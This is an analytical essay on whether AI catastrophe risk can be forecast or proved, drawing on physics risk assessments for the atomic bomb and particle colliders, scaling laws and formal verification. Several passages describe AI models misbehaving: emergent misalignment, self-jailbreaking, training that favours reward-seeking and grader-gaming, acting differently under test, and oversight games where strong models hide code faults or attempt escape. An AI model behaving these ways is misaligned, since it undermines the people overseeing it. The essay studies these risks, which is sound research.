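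Researchers can use the loss to plan a budget, but they can learn little from it about what the model will be able to do. The loss is an average over a huge amount of text, so a rare skill hardly affects it. Suppose a dangerous piece of knowledge matters for one token in a million, and learning it raises the probability the model gives the right token from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, so the average falls by 0.0000045. A forecast of the loss accurate to 0.01 could miss this skill and two thousand others like it.

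Abilities can also appear much more suddenly than the loss falls. If a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed in about 60% of attempts. A forecaster could predict this jump by counting the steps and forecasting the accuracy of each one, but only for a task they had thought of, and nobody has a list of everything a new model might be able to do.

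N and D are amounts, so the formula doesn't account for motives, what the text is about, or what developers do to the model afterwards. Training on insecure code produced emergent misalignment and training on secure code did not, though the two datasets could have been the same size.

### Looking inside a model

If average error can't reveal what a model will do, researchers might find out by examining the model itself. Interpretability researchers try to do this, and they have made real progress. Much of their work concerns neurons, the small units of a network. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives and passes on a single number, called its activation. Researchers have generally thought that a typical neuron mixes several unrelated concepts. If so, looking at neurons one at a time would reveal little, and many researchers have instead trained extra networks to separate the concepts.

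Suppose that view is too pessimistic, and researchers could find one clear job for 90% of a model's neurons. The result would still be closer to a parts list than to an explanation of how the model works. In a model with a million neurons, 100,000 would remain unexplained. Researchers would also have to learn how the other 900,000 combine, and whether they combine in the same way on an unfamiliar problem.

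Developers can try to influence a model's behaviour without understanding its parts, by training it to have a good character. But they can't yet predict how widely the effects of such training will spread. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, narrow training on insecure code affected models' behaviour in all sorts of situations, but the effect mostly didn't spread when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code. Character training could likewise change a model's behaviour widely, or only in situations like those it trained on. No one yet has a theory of when the effects of training spread, which would be a big step towards predicting what a training run will produce.

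In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer writes that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and that he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated them. One example is self-jailbreaking, in which a model given harmless extra training in reasoning then reasons its way out of its safety training. This is far from a threat to humanity, but if Conitzer is right, such failures weigh against the view that insiders could predict the outcome of AI research if they were candid, because developers missed them despite being able to study their own models and training data as closely as they like.

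Some researchers are trying to build the missing theory. In December, a team from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026). The paper offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread through a model during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work on all of them, such as seeking a high score for its own sake.

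Training on varied tasks might strengthen a model's habit of working out what the grader wants. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward 1,000 times. If the developer spreads the rounds evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such trick can earn a reward only ten times, while working out what the grader wants can still earn one in every round. This prediction is worrying because developers vary the tasks to make models more generally useful. The field needs claims like this, which researchers can test by comparing models trained on narrow and varied tasks. But the prediction covers only the direction in which a trait will change, and getting from that to a probability of extinction would take many more steps.

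### When AI does the research

So far, people have chosen the experiments that produced these surprises, but that is changing. By May 2026, according to an Anthropic essay that Chen and colleagues cite, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company adopted. In mathematics, Abrishami (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*) found that the share of preprints crediting AI with some help rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of that rise may come from authors becoming more willing to acknowledge help they were already getting.

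Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that design better ones in turn, would take this further. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI would first speed up people's programming, then take over parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally run whole research projects by itself. Their predictions diverged beyond that point. One company researcher compared it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, because he couldn't see what would happen after people built something that improved itself so quickly.

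The interviewees were not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but in 16 interviews participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, often because of limits on computing or data. Company researchers tended to see a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected large obstacles. The company researchers may be better informed, since they have seen earlier objections fail firsthand. They may also have joined those companies because they already believed in rapid progress.

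Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Opus 5.5 has since beaten the experts at choosing experiments in Jaffe and Sherburn's study. But people had picked the problems, and deciding which problems are worth working on may be harder than choosing experiments.

Automated research makes prediction harder partly because small differences can grow. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop the next, and each later generation takes 90% as long as the one before. The waits are 12 months, 10.8, 9.7 and so on, which add up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 120 months, so in theory an endless series of generations would fit into ten years. If each generation instead takes exactly as long as the last, ten years will bring ten generations. Physical limits would stop the first series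 at some point, but nobody knows how soon. At the start the two cases look almost the same, because the second wait is just under 11 months in the first case and 12 in the other.

The direction of a system's improvement matters as well as its speed. Chen and colleagues separate bounded self-refinement, in which a system gets better by a fixed outside standard such as a set of programming tests, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard. Nearly all the papers they collected are about the bounded kind, usually with people still checking the results. A forecaster can say roughly what a system will get better at if its standard stays fixed, but this becomes uncertain once the system can rewrite the standard.

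### Three things that self-improvement might produce

Conitzer, who works on game theory, ran into a more basic disagreement in October 2026 at a meeting held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. His working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement. One member couldn't imagine a reasonable list and dropped out. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concludes that they wanted such different precautions because they were picturing different outcomes.

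The process might fizzle out and leave AI only somewhat better than it is now. If it does take off, Conitzer distinguishes three levels of what people imagine:

1. A much stronger version of today's AI, which breaks into computers and proves theorems with far greater ease but reaches the physical world only through connections that already exist, such as automated laboratories.
2. AI that acts in the physical world by itself, for instance by running robot factories that build more factories, but still reasons in ways that people can follow.
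3. AI that thinks about the world in terms people can't grasp, so that they see things changing around them without understanding what is happening.

He compares people at the third level to a dog whose owner is deciding whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog may have opinions about dinner, but no one could explain the move to it well enough to get a useful answer.

Conitzer says he doesn't know how anyone would argue that the second level is likely and the third is not, and he isn't sure that anyone has given the question much thought. There are some partial arguments. In its essay on self-improvement, Anthropic expects ordinary delays to set the pace for most people, since even a highly intelligent AI would have to wait decades to learn a drug's effects over decades. Conitzer reads this as a forecast of the first level, or perhaps the second. The argument works well for drug trials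 but is less convincing for an AI that doesn't need to wait for human institutions. Others hold that people can eventually understand anything, which would rule out the third level. Conitzer doubts that people can, because even physicists who can calculate the result of a quantum experiment may lack a good intuitive grasp of the physics.

This gap directly affects estimates of p(doom). Suppose two researchers agree that the chance of extinction would be 0.1% at the first level, 5% at the second and 50% at the third. If one is sure of the first level and the other is sure of the third, their estimates will differ by a factor of 500. On Conitzer's account, neither has a framework for showing that the other is wrong.

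AI might help with the forecasting, too. A version of GPT-4.1 with extra training predicted the results of experiments better than human experts did, and later models will presumably do better. But as AI systems become more capable, people will be less able to check a forecast that the next one is safe. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a setting they know well, people would find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI about its successor.

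### Gases, medicines and AI models

People often predict what a system will do without understanding its parts, so none of this proves that the outcome is unpredictable. Robert Boyle found in the 1660s that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, long before physicists agreed that gases consist of molecules. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and doctors had a good idea of what it would do for a patient long before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain.

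The gas is predictable because its pressure is an average over molecules that move almost independently, and 22 litres of air at ordinary pressure contain about 6 × 10²³ of them. Averaging over N things reduces random variation by a factor of roughly the square root of N, so the pressure varies by only about one part in a trillion. The scaling law works for a similar reason, since the loss is an average over a vast number of predictions of the next word.

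A single model in a position of power could cause human extinction, however well the others behaved, so the risk doesn't depend only on how models behave on average. AI models also aren't independent of each other the way molecules are. A company may run millions of copies of the same model at once, and the copies share the same faults, so their errors may not cancel out.

Medicines are a closer comparison, because a doctor cares about the single bad reaction as well as the average effect. Drug companies count bad reactions to estimate how rare they are. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them dies of it, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that it kills fewer than about one patient in 1,000. AI companies can count faults in the same way, and for everyday faults such as wrong answers they have far more cases than any drug trial. But a million test conversations without a dangerous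 act would only show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, a model that held a billion conversations a day could commit 3,000 dangerous acts in that time.

The counting also works only if later cases resemble the tested ones. In the late 1950s doctors gave pregnant women thalidomide, a sedative that had seemed unusually safe but had not been properly tested in pregnancy, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects. With AI, the case that matters most is a system capable of overpowering humanity, and tests on weaker systems may be as poor a guide to it as tests on other adults were to thalidomide's effects in pregnancy. Doctors could withdraw thalidomide and learn from the disaster, but nobody could do that after human extinction.

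Companies also replace their best AI models every few months, while aspirin stays the same drug for decades. And a model's output depends on the text it is given, so it may behave differently when that text looks like a test, whereas a pill's chemistry is the same whatever its label says.

Understanding the parts of a model wouldn't be enough to predict where the research leads either. Physicists know the laws that govern the movement of air, but weather forecasts lose most of their value after about two weeks, because small errors in the starting measurements keep growing. A complete account of every neuron in a model would greatly help researchers judge that model, but they would still have to guess what its successors will be like and what companies and governments will do with them.

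## How were the odds worked out for earlier research that might have destroyed the world?

AI researchers can't calculate where their work will lead, but physicists have at least twice tried to work out whether theirs would end life on Earth. In both cases the physical arguments were more convincing than the probabilities people attached to them.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

By 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, was worried that such a bomb could burn the whole atmosphere. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy they released might make more nuclei fuse, until all the air had burned. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in 1991 that several physicists had done the calculations and found this "incredibly impossible", as Yiu recounts in *The Fear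 of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (2020).

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared how fast a patch of very hot air gains and loses energy. It gains energy when nitrogen fuses and loses energy when its electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it. The burning can spread only if the gain at least matches the loss.

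Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists assumed a rate about as high as it could plausibly be. They made the most dangerous assumption at other uncertain points too, and in their calculations the air still lost more energy than it gained at every temperature. A real bomb briefly reaches tens of millions of kelvins. At 11 billion kelvins, according to Yiu, the air would gain only a thousandth of the energy it lost. The margin shrinks as the air gets hotter, and at a little over ten times that temperature the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Heating enough air that far would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, whereas the first atomic bomb was a sphere about a metre and a half across. Even then, the electrons would lose extra energy by colliding with light, an effect the physicist Arthur Compton had discovered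 in the 1920s.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller mentioned a distant possibility that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Later physicists did that work. In 1979 two researchers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains. The bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever exploded.

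### Three in a million

LA-602 gives no probability, but accounts of the bomb usually include one. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton, who had run one of the project's main laboratories. He told her he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) points out that LA-602 contains no results from which anyone could derive a risk. He asked Bethe about the number through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had already objected in the 1970s, when a radiation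 physicist revived the number in a magazine, writing that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Buck may have misunderstood Compton, but he never corrected her, so Kent thinks Compton probably did say it. If he did, one of the project's leaders thought a risk of three in a million was roughly the most he could accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 deaths on average.

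### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 the Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it would create a black hole, and others that it would tip empty space into a lower energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Physicists looked most closely at a third fear, that the collider would produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

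Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to look into whether the laboratory's collider, RHIC, could cause a disaster. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. For strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter, to be dangerous, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, the lumps would have to last long enough and carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Specialists considered each of these conditions unlikely.

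They also argued that nature had already run the experiment. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei, and they have been hitting things for billions of years. An earlier study had estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. If each collision had much more than a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of making empty space collapse, it would probably have happened by now. The chance that RHIC would cause it is therefore at most about

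2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

The panel missed a flaw in this reasoning. If empty space had collapsed in our region, no one would be here to count the collisions, so people will always find that their planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it using estimates of when planets formed, and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year. That is still tiny, but it is a far weaker limit than 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

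The evidence on strangelets had different gaps. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon. But a strangelet made this way would start out moving fast and might break up before it stopped, while one made in a collider could be nearly at rest. Arnon Dar and two colleagues tried to close this gap by considering head-on collisions in space, whose products would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years. This argument fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star but last long enough to do harm on Earth. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) describes several such loopholes. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that unlikely enough assumptions could defeat the evidence from nature, but replied that those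 assumptions wouldn't make a collider any more likely to produce a strangelet.

### How small is small enough?

Kent mainly objected to the level of risk the physicists had called safe. He multiplied each upper limit on the risk by the world's population, then about six billion.

| Evidence from nature | Highest chance of catastrophe it allows in ten years of RHIC | Average deaths at that chance |
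|---|---|---|
| The Moon's survival, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main estimate | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| The Moon's survival, middle assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| The Moon's survival, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

No government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. Yet Dar's team called their limit "safe and stringent" and wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. At one chance in 50 million per decade, the expected number of catastrophes over that time is one. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent objected, and in the revised version they took no position on how much risk is acceptable. Kent understood that the government had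 already authorised RHIC, based partly on the first version.

Kent suggested borrowing a standard from British rules on nuclear waste, under which the risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people could not exceed one in a million a year. To keep the average number of deaths the same, the chance of killing six billion people would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If future generations count as well, his rough estimate of the lives at stake rises to 10¹⁷ and the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

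One of Dar's co-authors called it "absurd" to multiply such a risk by the global population. A better objection is that research also has benefits. Kent partly accepts this, but answers that it is a case for taking the risk, not for calling it negligible. He also says that the figures in the table are limits, not estimates. If physicists' current theories are right, the true risk was zero.

By the time CERN was preparing its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, physicists had to take black holes more seriously. Frank Wilczek, one of Brookhaven's four reviewers, had ruled them out, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory had since undermined his assumptions. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity is strong enough at short distances for the LHC to make tiny black holes.

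Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, gave a series of arguments, each meant to hold even if the one before it failed. Physicists expect a TeV-scale black hole to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. If it didn't, it would probably carry an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago without harming it. These arguments don't cover black holes that are both stable and neutral. One made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

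The danger then depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left to shine. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have produced black holes that got trapped in white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars dense enough to stop them. Those black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see and know to be over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

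### The chance that the argument is wrong

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano later said in a talk at Oxford that the probability was less than 10⁻⁴⁰. No one is reliable enough to justify a number that small. If physicists published a thousand safety arguments as careful as this one, a few would probably contain a serious mistake.

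Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

P(X | A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is the only part that a safety report can calculate. Suppose the calculated figure is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The first term of the formula is then about one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the risk in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

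A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. One study of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments also have more places to go wrong. The exploding-star argument took around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give it a 0.3% chance of failing.

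Nuclear weapons scientists made a serious mistake of this kind on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. They understood the physics well, but had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb, would contribute almost nothing. Instead, fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which fuelled more fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, opens a talk on the risks of superintelligence with this test and says the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation.

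The designers of Castle Bravo predicted a yield that was too low by a factor of between two and four. An error that large could have eliminated the smallest safety margin in LA-602, which was 1.6, but that margin applied only at a temperature no bomb could reach, and it already included a deliberately exaggerated reaction rate. LA-602's conclusion could therefore still be right despite a large error. Castle Bravo's designers were trying to predict the actual yield, so they had no reason to exaggerate it.

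Uncertainty can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, but an estimate of one in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall. Their own argument could also be flawed. If it puts the risk at one in a million, even someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that it is wrong should raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million, which is a tenth of one in a million.

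The most practical remedy is to add independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Giddings and Mangano's layers of argument work this way, though not perfectly. In the case of RHIC, Kent had warned that the theoretical arguments and the evidence from nature weren't independent, since an error in the theory could also affect how physicists interpret the evidence.

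Ord and colleagues thought the LHC needed further analysis before it started. The hardest number to settle was P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument was flawed, which they said nobody really knew. Many physicists would put it extremely low, because a flaw in the proof that strangelets are harmless would not create strangelets. Careful people could read the same safety report and disagree about whether it was enough because they disagreed about this number.

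### What the physicists had

Three things made these calculations possible, and AI researchers have much less of each. The first was known physical laws. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't know how readily nitrogen reacts, but they knew that it couldn't react more often than its nuclei collided, and they knew how hot electrons radiate. So they could assume the worst and still get a reassuring answer. If AI researchers assume the worst about what a future system will want and be able to do, the answer is extinction. They have no law that limits either, since the scaling law predicts only a model's average error. A mathematical proof that a system can never do certain things would set such a limit, if anyone could produce one.

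The physicists were also studying events with clear limits. A bomb explodes in a fraction of a second, and RHIC's engineers knew roughly how many collisions it would produce. AI research involves many companies and a succession of models, and it has no final day after which the danger is over. Predictions also couldn't affect the rate at which nitrogen fuses, but a forecast about AI can change the risk itself. A government that believes the risk is 20%, for example, may act to reduce it.

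Finally, the collider physicists could compare their experiment with more energetic collisions in nature. Some cosmic rays strike the Earth with over 100 trillion electronvolts of usable energy, while the LHC was designed for 14 trillion. AI companies have no such comparison, because every system they have observed is weaker than the ones people fear.

*Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on how seriously to take warnings of disaster, plays down this contrast by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against its fatal launch in 1986 without large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to take warnings about AI seriously. The objection that tiny risks would forbid everything has little force when the claimed risks are so large. Evan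 Hubinger's figure of 10% over ten years averages about 1% a year, which is ten trillion times Kent's limit for colliders. Rough judgements can justify caution, but they may not show whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

Ord's formula shows how little a calculation would settle about AI. Suppose an AI company argues that its next model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and two outsiders both think there is an even chance that the argument is flawed. One puts the risk at 0.1% if it is flawed, for a total of 0.05%. The other puts it at 20%, for a total of 10%. The company's estimate makes almost no difference to either total. Most physicists saw no reason to expect a disaster from colliders even if the safety argument failed, but people already disagree about whether to expect one from AI.

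### A Compton constant for AI

Max Tegmark, who helped find the flaw in the collider argument, wants AI companies to attempt the calculation anyway. In 2025 he and three MIT students proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of superintelligence. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying that the companies building superintelligence must calculate a percentage, and that "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". The article also reports that he calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity.

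The name "Compton constant" is awkward, since Compton's number probably didn't come from a calculation. The number also varies by source. Buck reported three in a million, PC Gamer gives one in three million, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the constant, gives three in 100,000. The highest figure is 90 times the lowest. Engels and colleagues do call the story apocryphal.

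Engels and colleagues have AI models play games in which a weaker model tries to supervise a stronger one. In one game, the stronger model hides a fault in a computer program and the weaker one inspects the code. In another, the stronger model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company. They measure how the results change as the models improve, then extend the trend to larger gaps in ability, including cases where people use a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. For one fairly large gap, they estimate that supervision would succeed between about 10% and 50% of the time, depending on the game. In the game with the highest success rate, a supervisor guessing at random would also be right half the time.

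These games are only distantly related to the question of extinction. The researchers told the stronger models to misbehave, so the results don't show how likely an AI system is to misbehave without being told to. A model may write a good escape story without being able to escape, or lose a simple game but do better with more time and tools. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a useful estimate would need more realistic tests. Even a good estimate would give the odds of losing control, not the odds of extinction.

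It would also cover only one handover to a stronger system. If companies repeat the process with each new generation and the risk is 1% every time, the chance of still being in control falls to about half after 69 generations. Engels and colleagues call the time this takes the "control half-life". It depends on both how large the risk is each time and how often companies take it.

Publishing a calculation can be useful even when its result is wrong. Because the collider physicists had written out their assumptions, Kent could show how many expected deaths their standard of safety allowed, Tegmark and Bostrom could find the mistake in the physicists' argument from Earth's survival, and Giddings and Mangano could build a safety argument with several layers. An AI company that published its Compton constant with the working, instead of relying on a feeling that things will be fine, would let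 critics check its reasoning in the same way.

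## Could an advanced AI system be proved safe?

No known law limits an AI system the way physics limits a bomb, but software engineers can sometimes prove that a program will never do certain things. In a technique called formal verification, they start with a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. They then construct a mathematical proof that the program meets it for every permitted input, and a computer checks each step.

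A simple program might remove the minus sign from a number by multiplying negative numbers by −1 and leaving all others alone. Its specification is that the result is never negative. Many computers store whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and the program works for all of them except the lowest, whose positive counterpart is too large by one to store. On most machines, the result for that number is −2,147,483,648 again. A tester who tried a million random numbers would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting it.

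Anyone trying to prove the program correct would find the error. If the number is zero or more, the result is the same number, so it can't be negative. If the number is negative, the result is positive as long as the computer can store it, but there is one number for which it can't, so the proof fails. Once the programmer makes the program reject that number, the proof works and covers the other 4,294,967,295. A fast computer could try every input to a program this small. But a program that takes two such numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, which would take nearly 600 years to try at a billion a second, while a proof might be only a few lines longer.

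### A proof half a metre high

Engineers have done the same for a program that people use. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe in *seL4* what they believe was the first complete proof that a general-purpose kernel meets its specification. If their assumptions hold, the kernel will never crash or enter an endless loop, whatever requests it receives from other programs.

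The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof has 200,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and methods that others could reuse. Klein and colleagues thought they could verify a similar kernel in six person-years.

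The verification uncovered 144 defects in the kernel, in addition to 16 that student projects and an effort to adapt the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered before the verification of the C code began in earnest. Many were simple slips such as typing errors, but they could often have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The seL4 project's website gives similar evidence from CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for the processor). Testers spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and it was the only compiler they tested in which they could not find errors that produced wrong code.

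Klein and colleagues had to assume that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 600 lines of low-level code worked correctly. They also concede that a proof can't guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. Changes also took a lot of work to verify. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, and AI companies replace their best models every few months.

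A bigger difference is that engineers designed the seL4 kernel with a proof in mind. They listed more than 150 facts that had to stay true whatever the kernel did, for instance that two objects in memory never overlap, and most of the labour went into proving them. Nobody designed the inner workings of a trained AI model, so nobody can supply such a list, though interpretability research might one day provide parts of one. Engineers could already prove that the software running a model does its arithmetic correctly, but that proof would hold whether the model was harmless or dangerous.

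### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes argue that mathematics rules out any proof that an advanced AI system is safe, citing a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no general method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

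No general method can decide whether any given program will ever send a launch command to a missile. If someone had such a method, they could take any program P and write a new program that runs P with its output switched off, then sends the launch command if P finishes. The new program would be safe only if P runs forever, so checking its safety would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

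It can still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. Klein and colleagues proved that every request to the seL4 kernel finishes, even though no method could settle the same question for all programs. A checker can also return "don't know", and a cautious developer could refuse to run any program that gets that result. The theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a fixed neural network with a limit on the length of its input, because the possible inputs are finite and someone could in principle try them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an input of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, far too many to try in practice.

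### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues (2024), sets out how a proof might cover an AI system's effects on the world as well as its code. It argues that the developers of powerful AI should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that tests alone can't show that they do. It compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

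Their proposal has three parts. A lift is simple enough to show how they fit together.

| Part | What it provides | For a lift | For an AI agent acting in the open world |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings | How the motor, brakes and doors respond to each signal | How computers, companies, living things and people respond to anything the agent does |
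| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | The lift never moves with its doors open | The agent never causes serious harm |
| Verifier | Evidence, which anyone can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right | A proof for every sequence of button presses | A proof for every action the agent might take |

The guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of harm, such as one in a million a year, rather than an absolute assurance of safety. People arguing about p(doom) lack this kind of number.

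Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, two of the seventeen, want to base the world model on physics, because even a superintelligence can't break physical laws. Modelling every atom would take far too much computing, so they would use simpler models for larger things and check that each agrees with the more detailed one beneath it. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. He adds that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data on the world's initial state. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops tools for testing software, says in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

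Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They note that even with perfect knowledge of physics, no one could tell whether a molecule is poisonous without data about human cells. But they argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must itself have an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is not fully convincing. Just as a burglar can find one open window without the guard knowing about all of them, an AI system could understand the world well enough to make one dangerous plan work without anyone having a model that covers every way things could go wrong.

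The world model can include the chance that it is mistaken. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a guarantee that covers n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and an agent takes one action a minute, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 37% after a week, or about 10,000 actions. The real risk could be far lower, since an error in the model needn't lead to harm, but the proof couldn't show that.

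People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring the system to be safe for every behaviour in a wide range, which avoids having to understand human psychology or predict what each person will do. However, a verifier might then reject almost anything useful, because someone could misuse most good answers to chemistry questions.

### Writing down what "safe" means

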